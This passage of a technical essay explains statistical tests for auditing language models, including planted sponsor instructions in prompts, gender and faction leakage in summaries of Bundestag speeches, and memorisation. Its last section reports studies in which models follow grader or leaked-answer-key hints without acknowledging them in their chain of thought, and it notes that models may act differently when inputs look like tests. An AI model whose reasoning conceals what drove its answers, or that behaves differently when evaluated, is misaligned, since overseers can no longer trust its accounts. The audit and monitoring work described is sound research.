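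Comparing different regressions on the same records is more informative, because most of the noise cancels. In this example, a perfect regression would beat the flawed one by 0.01, with a standard error of only about 0.002. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of regression for both O and S. If they all miss the same pattern, though, the comparison won't reveal it.

Prediction error on unseen records can also differ from the error that enters the test. Shah and Peters usually recommend fitting the GCM's regressions on the same records being tested, because errors there are typically smaller. Lundborg and colleagues simulated one common kind of regression and found that its errors were sometimes much larger on new records than on the records used to fit it. They fitted their own regressions on separate records. An auditor should at least report which records they used to fit the regressions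 and whether the other choice changes the verdict.

An auditor should also check that the residuals average close to zero for every recognisable kind of record, such as applicants with a licence, long prompts or prompts in German. In the licence example, this check would reveal the 30-point error. The auditor can also train another model to predict the residuals from C, which covers more groups than a handwritten list.

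The auditor can also look for signs of regression error by refitting both regressions on a quarter, a half and all of the training records while keeping the test records the same. If the apparent dependence comes from regression error, it should usually shrink as the predictions improve, while a real dependence should settle at a value above zero. Adding test records without improving the regressions risks a false alarm, because it makes the test more sensitive to the remaining error.

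An auditor can also generate artificial values of S from the fitted regression, without using O, and run the whole procedure on them many times. The null hypothesis is true by construction, so the test should reject about 5% of the time. A different rate can reveal a bad threshold or a tuning method that overfits. But this is too easy a test of the regressions, because the artificial S follows a pattern the regression has already learned.

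Sometimes the auditor can avoid regression. Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026), in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, assume only that one of the two variables tends to rise with C. If a hiring model's scores tend to rise with years of experience, for example, the auditor can pair men with more experienced women. If gender has no further influence, the woman in each pair should score higher at least half the time. The auditor then swaps the scores within pairs at random to judge how far the data depart from this. The test keeps its false alarm rate at or below the chosen level at every sample size. It works when C is a measurement such as experience or a credit score, but prompts have no comparable order from low to high.

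None of the checks on regression would reveal the problem in the earlier hash example, where a hash of the prompt decides both whether to add a sponsor's instruction and which version of the model answers. Suppose one version recommends the sponsor 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the instruction has no effect. No ordinary regression can predict the hash, so every method predicts the instruction and the recommendation with a 50% chance for each. The methods all perform equally well, the residuals show no pattern by topic or length, more training data changes nothing, and the artificial data produce the right number of false alarms. Yet with 1,000 logs, T is about 6.5, and the GCM finds strong evidence of a dependence that does not exist.

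## A test on summaries of German parliamentary speeches

In September 2026, Simnacher and colleagues published an observational audit of two language models that had summarised speeches from the German parliament, the Bundestag. They asked whether a summary reveals the speaker's gender or faction (the party group in parliament) beyond what the speech itself reveals, and found that it does in every version of their test. But a model that receives only a speech has no information about the speaker beyond what the speech and its training data contain, so the result needs an explanation.

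### From speeches to numbers

Here O is the summary, S is the speaker's gender or faction, and C is the speech. The prompt contained the speech and a fixed instruction to summarise it concisely and objectively. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 always generated the most probable next token, so it would produce the same summary of a given speech every time. Qwen 3.6, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, generated tokens with some randomness. The speeches date from 1949 to 2022. The gender test used about 51,000 of them and the faction test about 54,000, with more than 100,000 others available for training embeddings for each test.

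Simnacher and colleagues replace each speech and each summary with an embedding, then apply the projected covariance measure, which tests whether features of the summary still predict S after adjusting for the speech. They call this procedure an embedded conditional independence test. They had to extend the measure because S has seven values, one for each faction. They have not proved that the extended version controls its false alarm rate across a broad class of distributions, and rely on simulations instead.

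Four general-purpose embedding models together turned each text into 1,120 numbers. In some versions of the test, the researchers added 768 numbers from a small German language model, which they had trained to predict the speaker's gender or faction from the text.

A poor embedding of the summary can hide a real dependence, but it can't create a false one. If the summary carries no information about the speaker beyond what is in the speech, neither does any embedding of the summary. A poor embedding of the speech is more dangerous, because the test then controls for only part of the speech's content and can find a dependence that doesn't exist.

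### What the embedding of the speech must keep

Write e(C) for the embedding of the speech. It is sufficient if

P(S | C) = P(S | e(C)),

so that the full speech says no more about the speaker's gender or faction than the embedding does. (It is also enough if the same holds for the embedded summary in place of S.) Suppose the embedding is sufficient and the null hypothesis is true. Someone who has both the speech and the summary then predicts S with the probabilities P(S | C). These depend only on e(C), so the summary adds nothing for someone who has only the embedding. A valid test on the embeddings is then also valid for the texts.

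An embedding can therefore discard a lot of information. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, had already trained embeddings to keep what predicts the two variables of interest and drop the rest. But if an embedding drops something relevant to both variables, that becomes an omitted variable, like the licence in the earlier hiring example.

Suppose an embedding records a speech's topic but not whether the speech attacks or defends the government. Among speeches with the same embedding, half attack and half defend. Opposition members give 80% of the attacks and 20% of the defences. The model writes "criticises" in 90% of its summaries of attacks and 10% of its summaries of defences, whoever the speaker is, so O and S are independent given the speech. But among speeches with the same embedding, 37% come from the opposition and have "criticises"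 in the summary (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1), whereas independence would give 25%.

Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, derived a formula for the size of this effect. If the null hypothesis is true, the correlation that remains between O and S after adjustment for the embedding is, ignoring its sign,

|λ| × √(R²(O) × R²(S)).

R²(S) is the share of the remaining variance in S that the full speech would explain, R²(O) is the same share for the summary, and λ is the correlation between the two missing parts. In the example, R²(S) is 0.36, R²(O) is 0.64, and λ is 1 because the same missing fact accounts for both parts, so the formula gives 0.48. If the embedding missed one fact that predicts only the speaker and an unrelated fact that affects only the summary, λ would be zero and a test based on this correlation would remain valid.

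More data can correct the regression errors described in the last section, but no regression can recover information the embedding left out, so false alarms become more frequent as the log grows. The auditor also cannot verify sufficiency from the log. Sufficiency is itself a conditional independence statement, that S is independent of C given e(C), so the same hardness results apply to it as to the original question.

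### False alarms in simulation

To see how much an insufficient embedding affects the results, Simnacher and colleagues kept the real speeches and Gemma's summaries but replaced the speaker's gender or faction with an artificial attribute. They generated this attribute from a 32-number embedding of the speech, without using the summary, so the null hypothesis was true. Any test that conditioned on those 32 numbers therefore had a sufficient embedding.

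In one simulation, the 32 numbers came from an embedding model in the Qwen family, and the attribute had two values. A test that conditioned on the other three general-purpose embeddings gave these false alarm rates at a nominal 5% level:

| Number of speeches | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 6% | 48% | 86% |

Adding an embedding trained to predict the attribute reduced the last figure to 38%. With sufficient embeddings, the rate stayed near 5% at every sample size for attributes with two or five values. The highest rate was 12%, but each rate comes from only 50 runs, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points when the true rate is 5%.

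When the attribute came from a different embedding model, Jina, leaving out that model's embedding did little harm. The remaining embeddings captured nearly everything that mattered, and no false alarm rate for these attributes exceeded about 13%. For a continuous attribute, even some sufficient embeddings caused too many false alarms with 1,000 speeches, but these subsided by 10,000 speeches as the regressions became more accurate.

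These results don't show that the embeddings are good enough for gender and faction. The artificial attribute depended on one weighted sum of 32 numbers, while nobody knows which features of a speech reveal the speaker's gender. The real test also used five times as many speeches as the largest simulation. A bias that adds 0.5 to the test statistic with 10,000 speeches raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 13%, an increase that is hard to notice in 50 runs. With 50,000 speeches, the same bias adds 1.1 and raises the rate to about 30%.

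### Sixteen rejections

Simnacher and colleagues tested both attributes and both models with four combinations of embeddings. The test reports a dependence when its statistic exceeds 1.645.

| Embedding of the speech | Embedding of the summary | Gemma, gender | Gemma, faction | Qwen, gender | Qwen, faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 24.7 | 34.7 | 34.1 | 51.3 |
| General and trained | General and trained | 4.2 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 18.3 |
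| General and trained | Trained | 3.5 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| Trained | Trained | 4.6 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 20.0 |

All sixteen tests reject conditional independence, with the largest p-value about 0.0002. But the statistic for gender in Gemma's summaries falls from 24.7 to 4.2 once the trained embeddings are included. The speeches evidently contained clues to gender that four modern embedding models had not captured, so at least part of the first result was an artefact. An auditor who had stopped at the first row would have reported overwhelming evidence of dependence. The main open question is whether a still better embedding would remove the remaining 4.2.

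### Why there should be no dependence, and how memorisation could create one

If a speech and its speaker have no connection to the model's training data, O and S are conditionally independent given C, even if the model relies on stereotypes.

Memorised training data can break this independence. Suppose a model trained on parliamentary records has memorised that a Green politician gave a particular speech, and this affects its summary. If a Social Democrat had given the same speech, the records would have contained a different name, training would have produced slightly different weights, and the summary might have been different. The summary then contains information about the speaker that is not in the text of the speech.

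Simnacher and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model that predicts a number for each case by averaging the recorded values of the k most similar cases in its training data. For a new case, the prediction contains no information about the case's own value beyond what can be inferred from its other features, and the test wrongly detected a dependence about 5% of the time. For a case in the training data, its own value is one of the k values averaged, so it makes up half of the prediction when k = 2 and a tenth when k = 10. The test detected this dependence more often when k was small.

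This kind of dependence is hard to identify because doing so requires comparing two possible training histories. With the actual weights held fixed, the summary depends only on the speech and any random sampling, so running the model again would reveal no separate effect of the speaker. The memorised link resembles the earlier hash example, in which the exact text determined the output in a way that no ordinary regression could predict. The dependence in that example was a false alarm, but the auditor wants to count this one as real because the model learned the link from a record of who the speaker was.

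The speeches may well have been in the two models' training data. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of text for training language models that includes 0.32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Bundestag plenary records, but this doesn't show that Gemma or Qwen was trained on them. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says that the data for Gemma 4 include public websites from the government sector up to January 2025, but it doesn't list the sites. Every speech in the audit dates from before January 2025.

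### The case for memorisation, and its weak point

Simnacher and colleagues consider their result consistent with memorisation. Their main argument against an insufficient embedding is a comparison of the last two rows of the table. Both use the trained embedding of the summary, but the third row adds four general-purpose embeddings of the speech. These lower the statistics only slightly, which suggests that the trained embedding had already captured most of the speech's information about the speaker. They concede that they can't rule out an insufficient embedding, though the missing information would have to be something that neither the general-purpose models nor the trained one could extract.

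That is quite possible, because the summarisers interpret text much better than the model that produced the trained embedding, which has only 134 million parameters. Suppose a speaker praises a minister sarcastically. The small model's embedding may represent the praise as sincere, while Gemma's summary correctly describes the speech as an attack on the government. The summary would then predict the faction better than the embedding does, although everything in it came from the speech. Qwen's statistics are higher than Gemma's in all eight comparisons, which could mean that the larger model has memorised more or that it interprets the speeches better. Simnacher and colleagues warn against using these differences to compare the models.

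To test embeddings, Thams and Lundborg had a small Qwen model write a reader's comment and a summary for each of 3,000 online posts, in separate calls, so the two texts were independent given the post. The sentiments of the comment and the summary had a correlation of 0.52. Adjusting for an embedding of the post reduced it only to 0.22, and the test gave false positives with every embedding they tried, including one made from the model's own activations. The regressions may also have been too inaccurate to use everything in the activations. Adding richer embeddings supplied almost none of the missing information in their experiments. This undermines the argument from the last two rows, because the general-purpose embeddings there may add little only because they miss the same information.

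A small omission could explain the gender result. The test computed its statistic on half of the speeches, about 25,400, so a value of 4.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 4.2/√25,400 = 0.026. Thams and Lundborg's formula gives this correlation if the full speech explains another 2.6% of the remaining variance in both gender and the relevant feature of the summary, and the missing parts match perfectly. If they match about as well as in the experiment with online posts, where λ was around 0.7, the full speech would need to explain about 4%.

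Simnacher and colleagues discuss three other explanations:

- The regressions may be inaccurate, since they use up to 1,888 numbers per speech. The statistics do not rise steadily with that number, which counts against this explanation.
- The embedding models may themselves have memorised the speeches. They could then add information about the speaker to the embedding of a summary that the summariser never had. Finding the same result for Gemma and Qwen doesn't help here, because both audits used the same embedding models.
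- The same politicians appear again and again, while the test assumes independent records.

The gender result could lose its significance because many speeches come from the same speakers. Suppose a typical speech came from someone with 40 speeches in the tested half, and the products of residuals that the test averages had a correlation of 0.15 within each speaker. The true standard error would then be about 2.6 times the one used in the test, and the gender statistic would shrink from 4.2 to 1.6, just below the threshold. The corresponding faction statistic would shrink from 11.9 to 4.5 and still be significant. An auditor could avoid much of this problem by treating speakers instead of speeches as the independent units when calculating the standard error, and by keeping each speaker's speeches on one side of the split between training and test data.

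Simnacher and colleagues say that, under the stated conditions, their test certifies that the summaries contain extra information. They also say that it can't guarantee that the embedding is sufficient, measure how much extra information there is or attribute it to memorisation. Since a sufficient embedding is one of those conditions, the audit has shown only that the summaries reveal more about the speaker than the embeddings of the speeches do.

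### How to tell memorisation from a poor embedding

Thams and Lundborg offer a partial remedy, in which the auditor declares in advance how much information the embedding may have lost. In one of their examples, the estimated correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, and the ordinary test gives a p-value below 10^-8. If the auditor allows predictions of O and S from the embedding to have up to 10% more squared error than the best predictions from the full text, the bias could be as large as 0.091, and the p-value rises to 0.07. The correlation of 0.026 for gender is far below that bound. But the auditor can't tell from the log whether 10% is the right allowance.

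The experiment with online posts could measure the bias because the model wrote 20 more comments and summaries for each post. An auditor can also generate more summaries of a speech but cannot draw a new speaker for it, so it remains unknown how much information about the speaker's gender the embedding misses.

Speeches given after January 2025, which Gemma can't have memorised, would provide better evidence. If the embedding is at fault, the test should also reject on these speeches, but if memorisation is at fault, the dependence should weaken or disappear. The model may still know returning politicians from older texts, so speeches by newcomers would be the best evidence. However, at the corpus's average rate of about 3,800 speeches a year, fewer than 8,000 would be available by the end of 2026. With 7,000, an equally strong dependence would give a statistic of about 1.6 for gender, and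 the test would miss it more than half the time. For faction the statistic would be about 4.3, so a failure to reject would suggest that the dependence had weakened.

The auditor could also estimate which old speeches were in the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a way to do this by comparing how well a model predicts each word of a document with how well it predicts the words of similar documents that were certainly not in its training data. If memorisation caused the dependence, the dependence should be stronger among the speeches estimated to be in the training data. However, only recent speeches are certain to be absent from that data, and they differ from older ones in topics and vocabulary. This weakens the comparison that the method's error guarantees rely on.

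Models with public training data avoid this uncertainty. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the complete training data of three such models for passages the models had reproduced. The models copied far less when prompted with ordinary sentences than with the opening words of a training document. A request to summarise a speech is closer to the second kind of prompt, because it contains the whole speech. But a search for copied passages would not detect a model that had memorised only who gave the speech.

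The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of an open model, one with the parliamentary records and one without, and run the same audit on both. If the embedding is insufficient, both sets of summaries should show a dependence, and memorisation should increase it only for the copy trained on the records. But that copy might just be better at understanding parliamentary German. To rule that out, the researchers could train both copies on parliamentary records but give each a different random half of the speakers. If memorisation contributes to the dependence, each copy's summaries should reveal more about the speakers in its own half.

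## Changing the input at random instead of reading logs

An auditor who can query a model can toss a coin to decide whether each prompt includes the planted instruction. The instruction is then present with a probability of exactly 50%, whatever else the prompt says. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) calls this the model-X setting, in which the auditor knows the distribution of S given C exactly and assumes nothing about how O depends on them. Most statistical methods instead assume a simple form for the output and as little as possible about the inputs. The paper focuses mainly on genetics, but its first examples are experiments in which researchers control the inputs, such as gene knockouts and test runs of climate models.

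### Why the impossibility result no longer applies

Shah and Peters's theorem concerns tests that keep their level for every null distribution, including those in which the late digits of C encode S. A coin toss rules those distributions out because no detail of the prompt predicts the result. In the hash example, if the auditor uses a coin toss instead of the hash to decide whether to add the instruction, each model version answers equally often with and without the instruction, and the false association disappears.

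The output can still vary with the prompt in any way, and the auditor doesn't need repeated prompts, a smoothness assumption or an accurate regression. Sutherland notes that in the model-X setting, some tests keep their level at every sample size and have power that tends to 100% against any fixed dependence as the sample grows.

Setting S by a coin flip also makes a dependence easier to interpret. In a log, the gender field may be associated with a first name that nobody recorded, and the output may depend on that name instead. A coin flip is independent of everything else, recorded or not, so if it is associated with the output given C, changing S must change the output.

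### The conditional randomisation test

Candès and colleagues' test for this setting is the conditional randomisation test. For a planted instruction it works as follows.

1. Toss a coin for each prompt, add the instruction if it lands heads, and run the model once.
2. Compute a statistic T, such as the difference between the recommendation rates with and without the instruction.
3. Keep the prompts and outputs as they are, toss a new coin for every prompt, and recompute T as if the new coins had been the real ones.
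4. Repeat step 3 M times and calculate

p = (1 + number of repetitions with T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

This is the same formula as for the permutation test, and the proof is similar. If O and S are conditionally independent given C, then P(S | O, C) = P(S | C). Given the prompts and outputs, the real coins therefore have the same distribution as the coins tossed afterwards. The real list of coins and the M artificial lists are M + 1 independent draws from that distribution, so they are exchangeable and the p-value is valid.

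Suppose an auditor tries 200 different prompts and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include the instruction, and 100 prompts get it. The assistant recommends the sponsor on 48 of the 100 prompts with the instruction and on 27 of the 100 without it. If the instruction had no effect, new coin flips would produce a difference of 21 points or more only about once in a thousand repetitions, so the p-value is about 0.001. With only logs of 200 different prompts, the auditor could not have run any valid test with useful power.

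The choice of statistic affects the power but not the false alarm rate. If T is the number of recommendations that came with the instruction (48 of 75), the p-value is about 0.01, because this number also varies with how many coins land heads. The auditor can choose T after studying the prompts and outputs, as long as they haven't looked at S. For instance, they could train a model to predict the recommendation from the prompt and base T on the prediction errors. Bad predictions would reduce power, whereas in the GCM they could cause false alarms.

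The coins don't have to be fair. If the auditor adds the instruction to 80% of shopping questions and 10% of all others, step 3 uses the same probabilities. Step 3 requires no new queries because it changes only the labels. It takes seconds for a single instruction and a difference in rates, but it can be slow when the statistic is complicated and there are many inputs to test. One of Candès and colleagues' simulations, with 600 inputs, took about three years of computer time, almost all of it on this test.

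### Running the same prompt both ways

The randomisation test does not solve the problem of opposite effects. In the sign-flip example, men and women still have the same overall invitation rate when a coin sets the gender field, so a test based on the difference in rates has about 5% power. The auditor could weight engineering and nursing posts differently, but would first have to suspect the pattern.

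Suppose an auditor runs a paired query, submitting the same engineering application once with the gender field set to "male" and once with it set to "female", and the decision reverses. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, this single pair proves functional dependence without a p-value.

Pairs also help when all the effects go in one direction, because they remove differences between prompts from the comparison. Suppose a deterministic model recommends the sponsor on 40% of prompts, and the instruction raises this to 50% by changing the answer on one prompt in ten. With one query on each of 200 prompts, a one-sided test of the difference in rates has a power of only about 40%. If the 200 queries instead run 100 prompts with and without the instruction, about ten pairs will show a change. One such pair is enough to show that the output depends on the instruction, because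 a deterministic model would otherwise give the same answer both times.

### When the model's output is random

Most deployed language models sample their answers, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. If a model recommends the sponsor 30% of the time with or without the instruction, 42% of pairs will disagree by chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore run the original and the altered prompt k times each. They embed the outputs and measure how similar the original outputs are to one another and to the altered ones. They then shuffle all 2k outputs between the two prompts and recompute the comparison to get a p-value. With three runs per prompt there are 20 possible arrangements, so an exact p-value cannot fall below 5%. Five runs per prompt give 252 arrangements, which lowers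 that minimum to about 0.4%.

Rauba and colleagues point out that failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that the test detected no shift in the chosen measure of similarity. Two answers that differ only in the supplier's name may have very similar embeddings, so an auditor concerned about a sponsor should count mentions of the sponsor instead of comparing embeddings.

The auditor can combine many prompts without letting opposite effects cancel by running each prompt twice with the instruction and twice without it. The auditor scores each output O as 1 if it is a recommendation and 0 otherwise, then subtracts a different output without the instruction from each output with it, which gives two differences per prompt. For each prompt, the expected product of these differences is the square of the instruction's effect, so it can't be negative. The auditor averages the products over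 all prompts and gets a p-value by shuffling the four outputs within each prompt.

Suppose the instruction raises the recommendation rate from 40% to 60% on half the prompts and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the others. About 1,000 prompts with four runs each, or 4,000 runs in total, then give 80% power. Canonne and colleagues' test on logs also needs four records with the same prompt, and for effects of this size and a million possible prompts it requires about 1.8 million records, up to a constant factor. An auditor who can query the model can generate the four records instead of having to find them in logs.

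Fixing the random seed removes much of the noise. Suppose the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and recommends the sponsor if it is below 0.30, or below 0.35 when the instruction is present. If runs with and without the instruction use separate random numbers, 44% of pairs disagree, hardly more than the 42% expected if the instruction had no effect. When both runs use the same number, they disagree only if it falls between 0.30 and 0.35, which happens in 5% of pairs, and the instruction always changes the answer to the sponsor.

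Fixing the seed works best for short outputs. In a long answer, one changed word may change every later word, and the auditor still has to decide which differences matter. Some hosted models do not reproduce an answer exactly even with the same seed, so an auditor should first run the unaltered prompt twice with one seed and go back to repeated runs if the outputs differ.

### Testing by betting

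An auditor who pays for every query would like to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but ordinary p-values do not allow this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking the p-value as data arrive will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

Testing by betting solves this problem. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets part of it against the null hypothesis in each round. After round t the wealth is

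Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + bₜ × gₜ),

where bₜ is the fraction at stake, chosen before the round, and gₜ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. The payoff must average zero if the null hypothesis is true, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The auditor reports a dependence as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% level.

Under the null hypothesis this is a fair game, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever rule the auditor uses for stopping. Wealth can't become negative, so if it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, an auditor who planned to stop there would have an expected wealth of more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor looks at the results.

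For the planted instruction, the payoff could be +1 when the assistant recommends the sponsor with the instruction, −1 when it does so without it, and 0 when it makes no recommendation. If the instruction has no effect, a recommendation is equally likely to have come with heads or tails, so the bet is fair. In the example of 200 prompts, the best constant bet would have been 28% of the current wealth. With 48 wins and 27 losses, the auditor finishes with

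1.28⁴⁸ × 0.72²⁷ ≈ 19.7,

just short of 20, although the fixed test based on the same count had a p-value of about 0.01. (The wealth may have passed 20 earlier, and then the auditor would have stopped.) The freedom to stop at any time costs some power. But the auditor who falls short can continue with more prompts, and can choose them in the light of earlier answers, because each new coin is independent of everything that came before.

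*Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) and *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (2022) developed betting tests for the model-X setting. Teneggi and Sulam use the approach to rank the concepts behind an image classifier's prediction. In their conditional test, O is the classifier's score for a class such as "dog", S is how strongly one concept, such as "tail", is present in the image, and C is the strength of the other concepts. For each image, they draw an artificial value of S from its distribution given C. A function learned from earlier images scores the real and artificial values by how closely they resemble real data, and the payoff is positive if the real value scores higher. If the concept adds no information, the two values are interchangeable and the bet is fair. A concept ranks higher the sooner the wealth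 in its test reaches the threshold.

With 20 concepts to test, some would pass a threshold of 20 by chance. Teneggi and Sulam therefore require a wealth of 400 for the first concept, 200 for the second, and so on, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

They tested this on photographs of animals with eight models that link images to text. For each species, they tested ten concepts that the species has and ten that it lacks, and checked whether the ten top-ranked concepts were the ones present. On a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, where 1 is perfect, the conditional test scored 0.57, a version that ignores the other concepts scored 0.65, and an older method based on a linear model scored 0.53. These differences are small compared with the reported variation of 0.11 to 0.14. The measure is also imperfect because it counts only present concepts as correct,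 and the lack of stripes may well help a classifier recognise a horse.

I would treat such a ranking as a rough guide. Teneggi and Sulam say they have no statistical guarantee for the rejection times. The order also depends on how well the test can detect each kind of relationship. In one simulation, a linear kernel missed a real conditional dependence at every strength they tried. In another experiment, 100 images were too few, and an irrelevant concept ranked above a relevant one. For real photographs, they estimate the distribution of S given C, so the limit on false alarms is only approximate. An auditor who ranks the parts of a prompt can avoid this approximation by switching each part on or off with a separate coin flip.

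Several later papers use betting to answer other questions about language models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) sends the same stream of prompts to two models, scores the answers, and bets that the scores differ. Zhou and colleagues let an auditor search for groups of inputs on which a system performs badly, and sometimes reach a conclusion with only 20 observations. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses betting to evaluate a model while choosing which questions to ask it, and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses it to help decide on updates. The test for behavioural shift would be the easiest to adapt. The auditor would send two versions of a prompt to one model instead of one prompt to two models.

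### When the auditor has to estimate the coin

An auditor can't toss a coin for the gender of real applicants. The randomisation test still works if the auditor knows how likely each applicant is to be a woman given the rest of the application, but that probability has to come from data. Berrett and colleagues proved that the false alarm rate is then at most

α + d,

where d is the expected total variation distance between the true and the estimated distribution of the whole list of S values, given the prompts or applications. They also proved that with many repetitions this bound is essentially exact for the worst choice of statistic and level.

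A small error in each record adds up because d covers the whole list. For example, the auditor might assume a probability of 50% when the true one is 51%.

| Records | d | Bound on the false alarm rate at a 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 73% |

An ordinary statistic is often much less sensitive. The difference in invitation rates would hardly change here, because the error is the same for every record. Errors matter most when they vary with C in the same way as the output does.

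Berrett and colleagues' own method, the conditional permutation test, protects against the constant kind of error. It shuffles the observed values of S, favouring the more plausible arrangements. Suppose the instruction accompanies one prompt with a probability of 80% and another with a probability of 10%, and it appears in the log with exactly one of them. The odds are 4 to 1 for the first prompt and 1 to 9 for the second, a ratio of 36, so the instruction should be placed with the first prompt in 36 of 37 shuffles. If the auditor's odds are too high by the same factor for every prompt, this ratio does not change and the test remains exact.

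The auditor can estimate the distribution of S from inputs without outputs, such as applications that the model never scored. If a formula with k unknown numbers describes the distribution correctly, Berrett and colleagues show that d is roughly proportional to √(n × k / N), where n is the number of records in the test and N is the number of extra inputs. With 1,000 records and 20 unknown numbers, N must be much larger than 20,000 to keep d small. Without such a formula, the estimate improves very slowly as N grows if C has many dimensions, as text does. The 2022 paper *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* warns that the model-X approach may be unsuitable when the distribution is hard to estimate. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives better error bounds for estimated distributions, but a poor estimate can still cause false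 alarms.

Even with a real coin, the system may fail to carry out the result. A long conversation might push the instruction out of the text the model can read. The auditor should then compare outputs by how the coin landed, not by whether the instruction remained, because the prompt affects whether it remains. This weakens the measured effect but keeps the test valid.

### Attributes that run through the whole text

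An auditor can add or remove a planted instruction because it is a separate line. An applicant's gender is harder to change on its own, because it may show in the name, job history and writing style as well as in any words that state it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) avoids this problem by building each prompt from a template, so that two versions differ only in the words that state the attribute. This cleanly tests the effect of those words. But *DAIQ* (2025) examines demographic cues carried by linguistic style, which a template can't vary separately because changing the style also changes much of C.

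Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the text. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a model to remove identity markers, flattery and stated opinions from a conversation, then has a fresh copy of the audited model answer the rewritten version. Rewriting can easily go wrong, so the instructions say that the rewriter must reproduce any code or essay character for character and must not mention what it removed or tell the audited model to ignore anything.

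The rewritten text may also be shorter, clearer or more formal than the original, which may affect the model's output. An auditor can reduce this problem by rewriting every application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and comparing the two rewrites. But if the rewriter gives the woman a less assertive style, the test also measures the effect of that style. The coin then determines which instruction the rewriter receives, and the result reflects everything the rewriter changed in response.

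### Artificial inputs and recognisable tests

Choosing a detail by coin flip, regardless of the rest of the prompt, can produce combinations that never occur, such as an application from a man on maternity leave. The model's response to such an application is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) inserts eight combinations of race and gender into each of 98 real sentences from hospital records. The surrounding text is therefore realistic, but an inserted race or gender may still not fit it.

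The auditor can set the coin's probabilities to match how often each value of S occurs with similar text, and leave out prompts for which only one value is plausible. The test remains valid, but its result doesn't apply to the prompts left out. To test planted instructions more naturally, the company that runs the assistant could find users whose memories already contain the line and remove it for a random half of them. The prompts would be real, and nobody would receive an instruction they didn't already have.

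*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues that audit prompts should be indistinguishable from ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognises them could send them to a different model. A model could also behave differently on inputs that look like an evaluation. In either case, failing to find a dependence would be weaker evidence that none exists in ordinary use, but a dependence found during the audit would still be real for the inputs tested.

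Providers can recognise paired queries especially easily, since few ordinary users submit the same application twice under different names. An auditor can spread the pairs over several accounts and weeks, but the provider may update the model in the meantime. The randomisation test with one query per prompt avoids pairs altogether, but it needs more queries to detect the same effect. Opposite effects can again cancel unless the auditor chooses a statistic that separates them.

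## What experiments show for instructions, attributes and evidence

Researchers have run paired experiments on the monitor's three cases: hidden instructions, protected attributes and retrieved documents. Many also check the model's own account of its answer, given in its written reasoning or citations. A monitor can read this account without extra queries, but the account is often wrong about which inputs mattered.

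### Hints in exam questions

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before giving a final answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that biased features of a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with added hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

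*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed to the hinted one. Another model judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. Here O is the chosen answer, S is the hint and C is the question. The comparison tests for interventional dependence with C fixed, one output at a time.

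| Hint | Influenced answers, out of 5,976 | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

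The sixth hint, which consisted only of moving the wrong answer to the first position, influenced 186 answers. Across the other five hints, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of influenced answers. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not consistently higher for larger models.

Young ran each version of a question only once, so some answers counted as influenced may have changed by chance, with no influence to acknowledge. The sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this happened. If chance produced all 186 changes under that hint, and 186 of the 650 under the earlier-conversation hint, then the earlier-conversation hint caused the other 464. Its acknowledgement rate would rise from 35.5% to at most about 50%, so chance cannot explain most of the unacknowledged changes.

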